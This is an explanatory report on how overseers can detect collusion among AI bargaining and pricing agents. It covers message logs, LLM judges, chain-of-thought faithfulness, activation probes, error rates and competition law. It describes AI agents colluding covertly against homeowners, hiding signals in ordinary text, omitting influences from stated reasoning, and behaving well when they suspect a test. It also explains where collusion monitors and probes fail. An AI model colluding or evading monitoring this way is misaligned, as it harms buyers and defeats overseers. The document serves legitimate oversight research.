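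Across 1,800 pairs of trained Q-learning programs, three measures of such detours correlated with a measure of collusive profit at 0.57 to 0.67 in absolute value. The method requires no information about costs or demand, which is an advantage over the regret audit. But it looks for sellers that return to a high price after punishing a rival, so it can miss those that would respond to a single price cut with a permanent price war.

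A language model's next offer can depend on every word it has read, so an overseer can test only a sample of situations. The overseer could run B with its full memory and have a scripted A cut its price from 9,500 to 9,000, then repeat the test twice, once with B's memory wiped and once with an unknown installer making the same cut. If B retaliates on later jobs only in the first test, it has learned to treat A differently from other rivals.

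Hartline and colleagues warn that tests on invented inputs can miss what an algorithm does in real use, citing Volkswagen, whose cars behaved differently during emissions tests. An agent might likewise recognise an invented homeowner, or its owner might tell it to behave well when it suspects a test. The overseer should therefore build the invented cases from real conversations and first check that the agent, given the same information, makes roughly the offers it made in the market.

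## Reading agents' messages, stated reasoning and internal activity

An agent that recognises an invented homeowner can behave well until the test ends. An overseer can avoid this problem by examining what the agents wrote and computed while they bargained with real homeowners. Messages are the easiest of these records to obtain, because a marketplace that carries them can also store them. The installer or the agent's vendor usually keeps the reasoning that a language model writes before it acts. Only whoever runs the model can access its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

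### Messages between agents

Experiments with people suggest which messages an overseer should look for. *How Communication Makes the Difference between a Cartel and Tacit Collusion* (Andres, Bruttel and Friedrichsen, 2022; published in the *European Economic Review* in 2023) studied 73 laboratory markets, each with three people acting as firms. From the second round on, the firms could chat for 60 seconds before setting prices. The competitive price was 3, and the firms' joint profit was highest at a price of 9. In 50 of the markets, a fourth person acted as a competition authority, who could read the chats during an investigation and fine the firms. In the other 23, nobody could punish them.

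The researchers sorted the chats with a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together. They treated topics that contained the joint profit-maximising price as explicit talk about a cartel. To find vaguer attempts to form one, they looked for words more prominent in the markets with fines.

Without fines, the firms discussed prices openly and almost always charged 9. With fines, they named prices less often, and fewer markets reached 9. Andres and colleagues estimate that about a fifth of the effect of fines on prices came from this drop in explicit price talk. Some firms hinted instead, for example by discussing contrived excuses for a price rise. These hints did not raise prices, though they may have helped keep them from falling.

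Andres and Bruttel (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Communication and collusion in oligopoly experiments*, a later analysis of data from many such experiments. They found that agreements on specific behaviour explained why communication increased collusion. Other topics, such as joint benefit, trust and threats of punishment, had no effect.

An overseer of the heating marketplace should therefore search first for messages that fix a price, a role or an order of offers. "Nobody goes below 9,500" is much stronger evidence than "we all need healthy margins". But vague messages may work better between AI agents than between people, because copies of one model already tend to make the same choices and may need only a hint to settle on the same price.

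### Scoring talk and action separately

A marketplace with thousands of conversations can use a language-model judge, which scores each transcript according to written instructions, for example from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 5 (a clear case). The scores are based on what the agents said, which may differ from what they did.

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured both for nineteen models. The agents divided up work such as software tasks or hospital transfers and were told to do what was best for the whole group. In some runs, two of the agents also had a secret channel. GPT-5.4 rated the messages on the 0-to-5 scale, and the actions were scored using a measure called coalition advantage.

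Coalition advantage compares the agents' regret, with the other agents' actions held fixed:

coalition advantage = average regret outside the coalition − average regret inside it.

Suppose the two agents with the secret channel could have earned 1 and 3 points more by acting differently, and two other agents could have earned 6 and 8 more. The average shortfalls are 2 and 7, so the coalition advantage is 5. The coalition came closer to its best possible result than the others did to theirs.

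When Nakamura and colleagues added a secret channel without changing the instructions, coalition advantage rose for 11 of the 19 models, but the judge's score rose by at least one point for only 2. When they also told the two agents to maximise their own joint reward, each measure passed its threshold for 15 models. The two measures had a weak, slightly negative correlation across models, so models whose agents talked more about colluding did not gain more from it.

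The two measures together give four possible results:

| | Coalition gains an advantage | Coalition gains no advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Messages about colluding | Direct collusion | Attempted collusion, or "collusion on paper" |
| No such messages | Hidden collusion | No sign of collusion |

An overseer who reads only the messages will miss hidden collusion and may overstate the harm from failed attempts to collude. For instance, A and B might agree in writing to quote 9,500 pounds. If B then quotes 8,000 because its installer needs the work, the homeowner still gets a competitive price, even though the log contains an agreement.

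The evidence for hidden collusion is weaker than it looks from the count of 11 models. If the channel made no difference and each model's advantage were equally likely to rise or fall, at least 11 of 19 would rise about one time in three, and at least 15 about one time in a hundred. A private channel can also help honest agents divide their work. In one example, an agent used it to claim a task that suited its skills and suggest that the pair avoid duplicates. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having more room to communicate.

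The judge's scores may also depend on an agent's writing style. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote tersely, and its score did not change when it gained the channel. Models with larger increases, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote more and showed more willingness to coordinate. An overseer should therefore test a judge on honest agents that use the same model before relying on the judge's scores.

Coalition advantage must be changed before it can detect good-cop/bad-cop. In the earlier audit, A's regret was at least 780 pounds per encounter, while B had little or none, so their average is about 390. If two outside installers have an average regret of 100, the coalition advantage is −290 pounds, which makes A and B appear to be doing badly because A's sacrifice counts as a failure. The group's joint profit is a better guide, if the overseer can estimate what its members would have earned by competing. In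 the earlier example with harsh agents, the group earned 2,800 pounds per homeowner, compared with 1,000 under competition.

### What a message log would show of good-cop/bad-cop

The table shows what an overseer might find if A is harsh and B mild. "Notes" are what an agent stores for later jobs.

| Explanation | Messages between A and B | Instructions and notes |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit agreement | Prices, roles or an order of offers, and perhaps a way to share the profit | Notes that refer to the agreement |
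| Common control | Possibly none | Complementary instructions from one owner |
| Tacit role division | None about roles | Notes on how rivals behave and which responses have paid |
| Independence | None, or ordinary business such as a referral | Instructions and notes that make sense for each installer alone |

If the agents explicitly agreed on a tactic, the plan should come before the conduct. A message from B to A such as "you quote 13,000 first, I'll come in at 9,500 once she objects" matters most if both agents then do this and had behaved differently before. For example, A's quotes for similar houses might have been near 9,000 until the message and near 13,000 afterwards. If A had always quoted 13,000, the message would show that B knew about A's habit and wanted to use it, but A might have quoted the same without the message.

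When one owner controls both agents, the message log may be empty, and neither agent has to know that it has a partner. The owner can tell A never to go below 13,000 and tell B to be kind and reply late, without mentioning either agent to the other. The overseer would have to compare the two sets of instructions and find out who wrote them. Edits to both from the same account within the same minute would be more informative than a long message log.

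Tacit role division is the hardest to recognise. B might write in its notes, "Wait for A's quote. Homeowners then accept 9,500." A competent independent seller could learn the same thing, so the overseer needs to know why A keeps quoting high prices. If A writes that it gives up these jobs because B leaves it other jobs, the two depend on each other. If A is only following its installer's price list, B is taking advantage of a rival's high prices.

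The messages to the homeowner belong in the log too. In other runs, Nakamura and colleagues told colluding agents to persuade the rest of the group. Presenting a poor choice as helpful advice worked most consistently, while claims of authority and offers to trade favours sometimes backfired. The targets were AI agents, but the result is a reason to read B's friendly advice as closely as A's threats.

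Agents may also conceal signals in ordinary text, so a log without any visible agreement does not prove that they are independent.

### The reasoning a model writes before acting

If B writes "A has asked for 13,000, so now I come in as the reasonable one" before it could have seen A's quote, the overseer has strong evidence that the two are coordinating. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) provides evidence that an agent whose reasoning is honest and contains no such plan need not be independent.

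Lee and Park had copies of nine models compete in pairs, and copies of eight of them in groups of three, in a price-setting market like the one Fish and colleagues used. In each of 300 rounds, every seller wrote out its reasoning before choosing a price. Lee and Park then checked the reasoning in two ways.

One check, structural faithfulness, measures whether the seller's reasoning named the factors that its prices followed. When there were two sellers, another language model listed the causal claims in the reasoning, such as a claim that the rival's price affects the seller's profit. A statistical test then identified which past figures helped predict later ones. A score of 1 means the links claimed in the reasoning were identical to those found by the test.

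The other check, intent faithfulness, tests whether the seller's stated attitude matched its conduct. Lee and Park labelled the reasoning in each round as competitive, cooperative or neutral based on the words in it, and labelled each price by whether it was below, above or close to the rival's previous price. The gap between the two sets of labels ranges from 0 to 1, and is 0 when each label is equally common in both sets.

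The table gives results for five of the models with two sellers. Profit is on a scale where 0 is the competitive level and 1 is the monopoly level.

| Model | Profit | Structural faithfulness | Intent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | −1.13 | 0.70 | 0.41 |

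Lee and Park found no significant relationship between profit and structural faithfulness across nine models, though nine are too few to rule out a moderate one. GPT-5 described the causes of its behaviour more accurately than any other model, yet its profit was more than halfway to the monopoly level. Claude Sonnet 4.5 colluded most and was open about its cooperative intent, but was less accurate about what drove its prices. Both models also kept profits above the competitive level with three sellers.

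In the heating case, for example, B might write, "A and C are at 9,500. If I go lower, they will follow, so I'll stay where I am." Every word could be true, and the homeowner would still pay too much. An agent can describe tacit coordination honestly, so honest reasoning doesn't prove that the agent is acting independently.

Lee and Park go further and conclude that monitoring written reasoning cannot serve as a safeguard on its own. Their experiment supports this only in part, since they did not ask a monitor to read the reasoning and pick out the collusive markets. By their own account, a regulator could have recognised the coordination in the Claude models' reasoning. Their measure of intent is also crude. Two sellers that both hold the monopoly price count as neutral, because neither charges more than the other. GPT-5's average structural faithfulness score of 0.59 with three sellers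 is also hard to reconcile with the statement that its stated and measured links matched perfectly in most runs.

An agent's stated reasoning can also omit what influenced its decision. Lee and Park cite Chen and colleagues (2025), who found that when reasoning models used a hint, they mentioned it less than 20 percent of the time. The lack of an explicit plan in an agent's reasoning is therefore only weak evidence of independence, although finding one is strong evidence of coordination. An overseer can test the stated reasoning by changing agent A's quote in a recorded conversation and checking whether agent B's next offer changes in the way B's reasoning implies.

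### Reading a model's activations

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise collusion and built a benchmark, NARCBench, to test them.

The training data came from committees of four agents that voted on a choice between two options. There were 50 scenarios in 17 fields, including medicine and finance, and each scenario ran twice. In one run, all the agents were honest. In the other, two of them had instructions to steer the vote towards a chosen option and could talk in private beforehand. The probe learned a direction d in the activations that best separated the colluders from the honest agents. An agent's score is then

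s = z · d,

where z is the list of its activations, rescaled to a common standard. The score is high when the activations point in the colluders' direction.

Rose and colleagues combined the agents' scores in five ways. The simplest takes the highest score in the group. Another subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest. If the scores are 2.4, 2.0, 0.3 and 0.1, the result is 2.2 − 0.2 = 2.0. This second method works best when exactly two of the four agents collude. If three agents collude and each scores about 2.3, while the honest fourth scores 0.1, the result falls to about 1.1 even though more agents are colluding.

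The main measure is the AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen colluding group above a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. On committees from fields left out of training, the probes reached 1.00 with all four models that Rose and colleagues tested. In a card game with covert signals, the best method for each model reached 0.99 to 1.00 without further training.

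Six other kinds of task, including sabotaged code reviews and share-price manipulation, were harder. With a false alarm rate of 1 percent, the best method caught only 38 percent of colluding groups. This part of the benchmark had only 36 honest runs, so a 1 percent rate means that the method flagged none of them. The best method also varied by task, and an overseer would not know in advance which to choose.

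#### From instructed to emergent coordination

Agents in a marketplace may start to coordinate without being told to. Rose and colleagues tested this with a task much like Cahyono's, in which two agents approved work they could not properly check. At least one agent colluded in 229 of 480 rounds. Two of the five detection methods partly transferred to this task, with AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.64, and the other three did no better than guessing.

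The agents admitted to the collusion in their written justifications and reflections in only 2 of the 229 rounds. They may have hidden it, but Rose and colleagues do not know whether the agents colluded deliberately or merely judged badly. If the agents judged badly, there may have been no plan for a probe to find.

### Why a collusion detector can look better than it is

In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (November 2026), Mohsin and Rahman suggest another reason for the weak results on emergent collusion. They argue that such probes mostly detect that an agent was told to collude. The paper describes three pitfalls in testing these detectors, using 2,500 committee discussions and 1,476 code reviews, with most of the agents running on Qwen3-14B.

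#### Reading the outcome

A detector tested after a committee has voted can rely on the result alone. A rule that flagged any group with a vote for the colluders' option reached an AUROC of 0.990. Before the vote, the same rule detected nothing, and the scores of two language-model judges fell from 0.97 to 0.67.

Mohsin and Rahman therefore score every attempt before the vote, including the 588 of 1,000 that failed. They compare these attempts with ordinary honest groups and with groups that had an open reason to favour the same option, such as a public notice about costs. On the heating marketplace, a detector tested only on groups that ended at 9,500 pounds might learn to recognise high prices, so the comparison should include independent installers that charge 9,500 pounds because equipment has become more expensive.

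#### Reading the instruction

In the earlier benchmark, every colluder had instructions to collude and no honest agent did. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that refused to collude after receiving the same instructions and a note saying they had decided against it. A probe built using Rose and colleagues' method could not distinguish colluders from these refusers (AUROC 0.46). Mohsin and Rahman also tested their own reconstruction of AcMAS, another published detector, which flagged 88 percent of colluders and 85 percent of refusers.

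This mistake could punish the wrong installer. Suppose A proposes a price floor of 9,500 pounds to B, and B refuses and quotes 8,000. A detector that reacts to the proposal would flag B along with A.

Training a probe with refusers among the honest examples raised its AUROC to 1.00, but this fell to 0.61 when the researchers removed the instruction and the private messages from the text and scored the same replies again. The probe wasn't trained on text shortened this way, which may explain part of the drop. On code reviews and with two other models, the AUROC fell less, to between 0.75 and 0.80.

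For a fairer test, Mohsin and Rahman gave all the agents the same prompt and let each decide whether to join. A probe trained on these choices cannot rely on differences in the prompt. It still reached 0.73 on the shortened text, so the activations contain some information about the decision. At a false alarm rate of 1 percent, the best version of this probe caught only 45 percent of attempts.

The researchers also trained some agents on colluders' replies so that they pursued the goal without an instruction in the prompt. The probe trained with refusers separated these agents from agents trained on honest replies almost perfectly, with a score of 0.995. But at the threshold set on the earlier data, it flagged 21 percent of the groups trained on honest replies. The probe may have detected the style of the training replies rather than a goal.

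#### Too little evidence in the public text

A probe may outperform a judge because it has access to more information. In 57 percent of the committee attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the chosen option before the vote. The best detector based on public positions that Mohsin and Rahman could build caught 5 percent of all attempts at a false alarm rate of 1 percent, while the probe trained with refusers caught 86 percent. Most of this gap arose because the public discussion revealed so little, and much of the probe's lead came from its access to the instruction.

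To measure how much the public text can reveal, the researchers paired each of 300 colluding groups with a group that refused to collude, matching scenario, wording and group size. The reader of public positions picked the colluding group in 67 percent of pairs, where guessing would get 50 percent. An overseer should make a similar comparison before paying for access to activations.

Collusion is sometimes easier to detect from agents' messages than from their internal activity. On another team's recordings of agents that colluded without being told to, the probe did no better than guessing. A simple classifier based on the words in the messages reached 0.89, because these agents discussed the collusion openly.

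#### Comparison groups for a heating marketplace

The table shows what the main comparison groups would look like in bargaining. If a detector flags these groups as often as coordinating ones, it is responding to something other than coordination.

| Comparison group | Example | What the detector may be reading |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with an open reason for the same result | All three charge 9,500 after equipment prices rise | The price |
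| Agents that refuse a proposal | B receives A's price floor and undercuts it | The proposal |
| Agents with honest private contact | A and B arrange to share a delivery of pipes | The private contact |
| Agents that choose freely under one prompt | Some accept a proposed floor and others refuse | The prompt |
| Agents that deceive alone | B invents a strict manager but has no partner | Dishonesty |

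The last group matters because a good cop often lies. In the first version of Mohsin and Rahman's benchmark, which had no refusers, a probe flagged a "colluder" with no partners every time, so it could not have been detecting a link between agents.

Probes may also miss a good-cop/bad-cop routine when one owner controls both agents. If the owner never tells A and B about each other, neither agent's activations can represent a joint plan for a probe to detect.

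A probe also needs a new threshold in each market. When Mohsin and Rahman moved one from committees to code reviews, it still ranked groups well, but the false alarm rate rose from the intended 1 percent to 2.5 percent, and it rose to 4 percent in the other direction. Neither they nor Rose and colleagues tested agents that bargain with a person, so a marketplace would have to set the threshold using its own honest agents. If the installers rent closed models, the marketplace would also need each vendor to run the probe.

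## From a flagged group to a finding: error rates, further checks and the law

Even a detector with a low false alarm rate can be wrong about most of the groups it flags if independent groups greatly outnumber coordinating ones. Before acting on a flag, an overseer has to estimate how likely the flagged group is to be coordinating.

### How many flagged groups are guilty

Suppose a heating marketplace screens 1,000 groups of agents, of which 50 (5 percent) coordinate. The screen flags 80 percent of coordinating groups and wrongly flags 10 percent of independent ones. It therefore flags 40 coordinating groups and 95 of the 950 independent ones. Only 40 of the 135 flagged groups, about 30 percent, are actually coordinating.

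The overseer then runs a second test on the 135 flagged groups. This test catches 70 percent of coordinating groups, has a false alarm rate of 5 percent, and makes errors unrelated to the screen's. It flags 28 of the 40 guilty groups and about 5 of the 95 innocent ones, so about 85 percent of the groups that fail both tests are guilty. In terms of odds,

odds after both tests = odds before × (h₁ / f₁) × (h₂ / f₂),

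where h is the share of coordinating groups that a test catches and f is its false alarm rate. The odds start at 1 to 19, the screen multiplies them by 8 and the second test by 14, which gives 5.9 to 1.

Requiring a group to be flagged by both tests misses 22 of the 50 coordinating groups. Passing the second test does not rule out coordination. About 102 groups are flagged by the screen but pass the second test, and 12 of them coordinate, which is more than twice the share among all the groups tested.

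The 85 percent figure also depends on the two tests making unrelated errors. Suppose the screen looks for similar prices and the second test looks for identical phrases. Independent agents that share a model may produce both. The second test might still flag only 5 percent of all independent groups, but 40 percent of those the screen has already flagged. It would then flag 38 of the 95 innocent groups instead of about 5, and only 42 percent of the groups flagged by both tests would be guilty. A flag from the second test would multiply the odds of guilt by 1.75 instead of 14.

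The table repeats the calculation for three starting shares. All of them are invented, because nobody has measured the real one.

| Groups that coordinate | Guilty after the screen | Guilty after two tests with unrelated errors | Guilty after two tests with a common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 53% | 12% |
| 5% | 30% | 85% | 42% |
| 20% | 67% | 97% | 78% |

The second test should therefore look for something that the most likely common cause can't produce. A shared model can explain why A and B use the same phrases, but not why B undercuts a quote from D and ignores the same quote from A. The overseer can also run both tests on unconnected agents that use the same model and count how often both raise a flag. The overseer can then use that count instead of assuming that the two tests' errors are unrelated.

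### When the overseer tests every pair

A marketplace with 20 agents has 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs. If no agents coordinate, a test with a 5 percent false alarm rate will still flag 9.5 pairs on average. The same 20 agents form 1,140 groups of three, and the test would flag about 57 of them. Testing just one pair every week would produce an average of 2.6 false alarms a year.

The simplest correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. To keep the probability of even one false alarm below 5 percent across 190 pairs, the overseer should flag a pair only if chance would produce its result less than once in about 3,800 tries. The correlation of −0.45 between A's and B's unexplained prices over 60 homes just passes this standard. A's record of quoting before B in 43 of 60 homes does not, since a fair coin would give at least 43 heads in 60 tosses once in 1,900 tries.

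This strictness makes real coordination harder to find. Detecting a correlation of 0.3 with 80 percent power takes 85 encounters when the overseer tests one pair, but about 213 with the correction for 190 pairs. A less demanding approach is to use the first few months of records to pick the ten most suspicious pairs, then test only those pairs on new homes, correcting for ten tests instead of 190. If a homeowner's complaint had singled out A and B before anyone looked at the data, the test of that pair would need no correction.

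### Matching the response to the evidence

How certain an overseer needs to be depends on what it plans to do. Let L be the harm that a response prevents if the group coordinates, and W the harm that it does if the group is independent. The response is worthwhile if the probability of coordination is above

W / (W + L).

Suppose a coordinating group would charge another 20 homeowners 9,500 pounds each instead of 7,000, costing them 50,000 pounds in total. Removing the group from the marketplace would prevent all of this harm, but if the three installers were honest, it would cost them 200,000 pounds. The overseer should therefore be at least 80 percent sure that they are coordinating before removing them. A warning to homeowners might prevent half the harm and cost honest installers 5,000 pounds in lost sales, so it is justified if the probability of coordination is above about 17 percent.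 A 30 percent probability would justify a warning but not removal.

A wrong accusation also harms buyers, because removing honest installers leaves fewer rivals to undercut the rest. A missed case may do more damage than the calculation includes, since other installers can see that the tactic is profitable and copy it.

| Response | Evidence that would justify it | Cost if the agents are independent |
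|---|---|---|
| Watch the group and keep all its records | One flag | Almost none |
| Ask for ownership, model and vendor details | A flag that recurs on new homes | Some paperwork |
| Warn the homeowner | A recurring flag that the answers don't explain, or a hidden common owner | Some lost sales |
| Separate the agents | An experiment or records that point to a link between them | Less undercutting, so perhaps higher prices |
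| Refer the case to an authority | Messages, payments, matching instructions, or sacrifices that no independent aim explains | Legal costs and a damaged reputation |

The overseer should secure the message logs before asking any questions, because questions can alert a cartel. It can warn the homeowner without accusing anyone, by telling her that the three quotes may not be independent and suggesting that she get a quote from an installer elsewhere. Her doubt about the quotes could be enough to weaken the anchor that A and C set together.

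A marketplace can separate the agents by hiding their quotes from one another, or by showing each homeowner only one agent from the suspected group alongside two from outside it. The second method gives the homeowner a real alternative even if the suspected agents are coordinating, and it harms the suspected installers less than removing them would.

### When coordination breaks competition law

A competition authority must prove more than coordination as defined at the outset. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade, and tacit coordination alone does not violate it. Hartline and colleagues recount that rulings in 1939 and 1946 found illegal collusion without any explicit agreement, but that more recent decisions require an agreement.

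A court can infer an agreement from circumstantial evidence. It looks for parallel conduct plus evidence that tends to exclude the possibility that the firms acted independently. These "plus factors" commonly include a motive to conspire, signs of contact, and conduct that would make no sense for a firm acting alone. In the heating case, they might include a payment from B's owner to A's, or evidence that B had access to a budget that the homeowner gave only to A. A's pattern of quoting 12,000 pounds and losing nearly every sale could also count, if its costs and workload don't explain it.

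A group flagged by two good statistical tests may be very likely to coordinate and still have broken no American law. The tests can show that the agents' offers depend on each other, but tacit coordination can produce the same result as an agreement.

If AI agents A and B agree on a price floor in messages to each other and neither installer knows, it is unsettled whether the installers have made an agreement. *Emergent Collusion in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Markets*, Ghaemi's survey of the research, lists intent and agreement among the main gaps in current law. An installer that reads the messages and lets its agent carry on would be in a weaker legal position than one that never saw them.

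#### Concerted practices in Europe

European Union law bans concerted practices as well as agreements, and British law uses the same two terms. In the Dyestuffs case of 1972, the EU's Court of Justice described a concerted practice as firms knowingly replacing the risks of competition with practical cooperation, without reaching an agreement. Under later rulings, authorities may presume that a firm takes a rival's plans into account if it learns of them and stays in the market.

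Suppose A writes to B that it will not go below 9,500 pounds. B never answers, but its installer knows of the message and B stops undercutting A. To find a violation, an American court would have to infer that B accepted A's invitation. In Europe, the message and B's later conduct might be enough.

The Eturas case of 2016 is especially relevant to a marketplace. The operator of a Lithuanian travel-booking system sent travel agencies a message announcing a cap on online discounts. The Court of Justice ruled that national courts could presume that agencies aware of the message had taken part, unless they distanced themselves from it, for example by objecting to it or reporting it. An installer whose software vendor announces that its agents will no longer quote below 9,500 should therefore object in writing.

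European law doesn't generally ban tacit coordination either. In the Wood Pulp case of 1993, the European Court of Justice held that parallel prices prove a concerted practice only if nothing else plausibly explains them. Three agents that learn from public quotes to stop undercutting one another would probably fall outside the ban on concerted practices.

### RealPage and the new state laws

The best-known American case about shared pricing software is against RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six property managers as defendants in January 2025. According to the department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), each landlord agreed with RealPage to share confidential data and to use software that both knew would align rents. Because the alleged agreements were with RealPage, the case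 did not depend on a promise from one landlord to another.

Installers that rent their agents from one vendor would be in a similar position if they knew that the vendor gave each agent the others' private quotes. Renting the same general-purpose language model would be much weaker evidence, because agents can use the same model without receiving any rival's data.

A federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (MLex, *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval*, 2026). RealPage did not have to pay damages or admit wrongdoing (Fortune, 2025). Its software can no longer use competitors' non-public data to recommend a rent, apart from narrow exceptions. Data for training its models must be at least 12 months old and not come from active leases. Landlords must be free to reject a recommended rent, and any limits on price rises and falls must be symmetrical. A monitor will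 check compliance for three years.

The Justice Department has also settled with several landlords, including Willow Bridge, which manages more than 240,000 homes. Under the settlement proposed in July 2026, Willow Bridge must let the government inspect the company's own pricing code, according to the department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026). An overseer that wants to inspect agents' prompts could cite this as a precedent.

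Other RealPage cases continue. In July 2026, a Tennessee judge ruled that five attorneys general could seek fines and injunctions but not damages for their residents, according to Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*. The federal government's case against RealPage ended without a trial, so it left open whether using shared software in this way amounts to an agreement.

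#### California

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 325* (2025) has been in force since January 2026 and covers every industry. It defines a common pricing algorithm as any method that two or more persons use and that draws on competitor data to influence a price or commercial term. The definition might cover three selling agents that run on one vendor's program and adjust to rivals' quotes.

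The law bans using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or coercing someone else to adopt the price it recommends. Using one is not illegal in itself. Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025) reports that legislators dropped an early draft's ban on algorithms that rely on competitors' non-public data.

The larger change may be procedural, because a complaint now only has to make a conspiracy plausible and need not allege facts that tend to exclude independent action. Adams James, Ohana and Smith write in *AB 325 and SB 763* that the law bans the same conduct as before but lowers the pleading standard. With evidence from screens and test purchases, a Californian homeowner's case might therefore get far enough for her lawyers to demand the agents' messages and instructions, though she would still have to prove the conspiracy at trial.

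#### New York

New York went further, but only for housing. Since December 2025, section 340-b of its General Business Law has banned landlords from setting rents with algorithmic programs that perform a coordinating function, according to HSF Kramer's *New York's Prohibition on Algorithmic Rental Pricing Programs Goes Into Effect* (2025). The section also bans licensing such software to facilitate an agreement among landlords not to compete.

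RealPage sued, and on September 29, 2026 a federal judge temporarily blocked the provision on setting rents. The court treated software recommendations as commercial speech and found that the provision probably restricts them too much, but called the decision a "close call" (Devlin, *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test*, 2026). New York's attorney general argues that the law regulates anticompetitive conduct, not speech, and has asked the court to reconsider (Law360, *NY Asks Court To Undo RealPage's Software Law Injunction*).

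The ruling is preliminary, but a state that banned shared bargaining agents would probably face the same objection. A ban on secretly passing one seller's quotes to another might be easier to defend than a ban on recommending prices.

### One hidden owner

Cartel law is hard to apply to companies under common control, because an agreement needs at least two independent parties. The US Supreme Court held in Copperweld (1984) that a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary cannot conspire under section 1 of the Sherman Act, and EU law treats companies under one controlling owner as a single firm. If A, B and C are trading names of one company, cartel law allows that company to set all three prices.

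An owner of both A and B is not allowed to deceive the homeowner about them. Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 bans misleading practices, including leaving out important information, if they are likely to change what an average consumer decides to buy. The CMA can fine offenders up to 10 percent of worldwide turnover. In the United States, the FTC can act against deceptive practices. The case for deception would be strong if B promised to beat A's price while one owner wrote both quotes, but weaker if the owner merely used several brand names, which is common and often lawful.

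Rules on disclosing AI don't solve this problem. The EU's AI Act requires companies to design their systems so that people know when they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. A homeowner could receive three such disclosures and still believe the agents had competed.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires many online marketplaces to collect each trader's name, contact details, payment account and registration number. A marketplace that compares these records can find sellers that share a bank account, but an owner can avoid detection this way by setting up separate companies with separate accounts. The Act also has no general requirement to tell buyers which traders share an owner.

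In the Ecoservice case of 2018, the Court of Justice held that related bidders for a public contract need not volunteer their links unless national law or the tender's terms require it, though a public buyer must investigate if it has evidence that their bids are not independent. A private marketplace can create a similar duty to disclose by requiring every seller in its terms to declare common ownership. A false declaration would then be a breach of contract, which is much easier to prove than a conspiracy.

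### Should the law judge outcomes or agreements?

The homeowner who pays 9,500 pounds instead of 7,000 loses the same amount whether the agents exchanged messages or merely learned not to undercut one another. Those who want the law to judge outcomes see no good reason to protect her only if the agents exchanged messages. They also expect AI agents to make cases without messages more common. Neves and Bussmann, who work for Brazil's competition authority, write in *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs* (2026) that current law struggles with purely automated collusion.

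The case for requiring an agreement rests mainly on what courts can establish and remedy. A court can look for evidence of an agreement, but tacit coordination is hard to distinguish from independent responses to rivals. Nor can a judge sensibly order a firm to ignore how its competitors will react. In 1988 Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, conceded that parallel high pricing was undesirable but thought it "close to impossible to devise a judicially enforceable remedy".

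That objection is weaker for software, because a court can order a vendor to remove a feature. Hartline and colleagues propose their regret audit as a legal standard that every pricing algorithm would have to keep passing. The RealPage settlement already regulates how software works, including whether its limits on price changes are symmetric.

But an outcome rule needs a competitive benchmark, and nobody has a reliable one for haggling between one person and several agents. Neves and Bussmann suggest that authorities simulate markets with language models to find conditions that encourage collusion. Their results changed between English and Portuguese, so a benchmark from such a simulation could depend on the language of the prompt. An outcome rule could also punish an installer merely for renting a model that bargains badly.

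Legislators are considering rules that would not require an agreement between firms. The California Law Revision Commission has proposed rules on single-firm conduct, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Such rules could in principle apply to a hidden common owner as well as a lone pricing algorithm. The proposal has no legal force unless the legislature enacts it.

Much of the disagreement depends on the penalty. An order to hide quotes or change an agent's software does little harm to an honest installer, so by the formula W / (W + L) it can rest on weaker evidence than a heavy fine. A rule based on outcomes is easier to defend if it leads only to such orders and punishment is reserved for firms that made an agreement or deceived the buyer.
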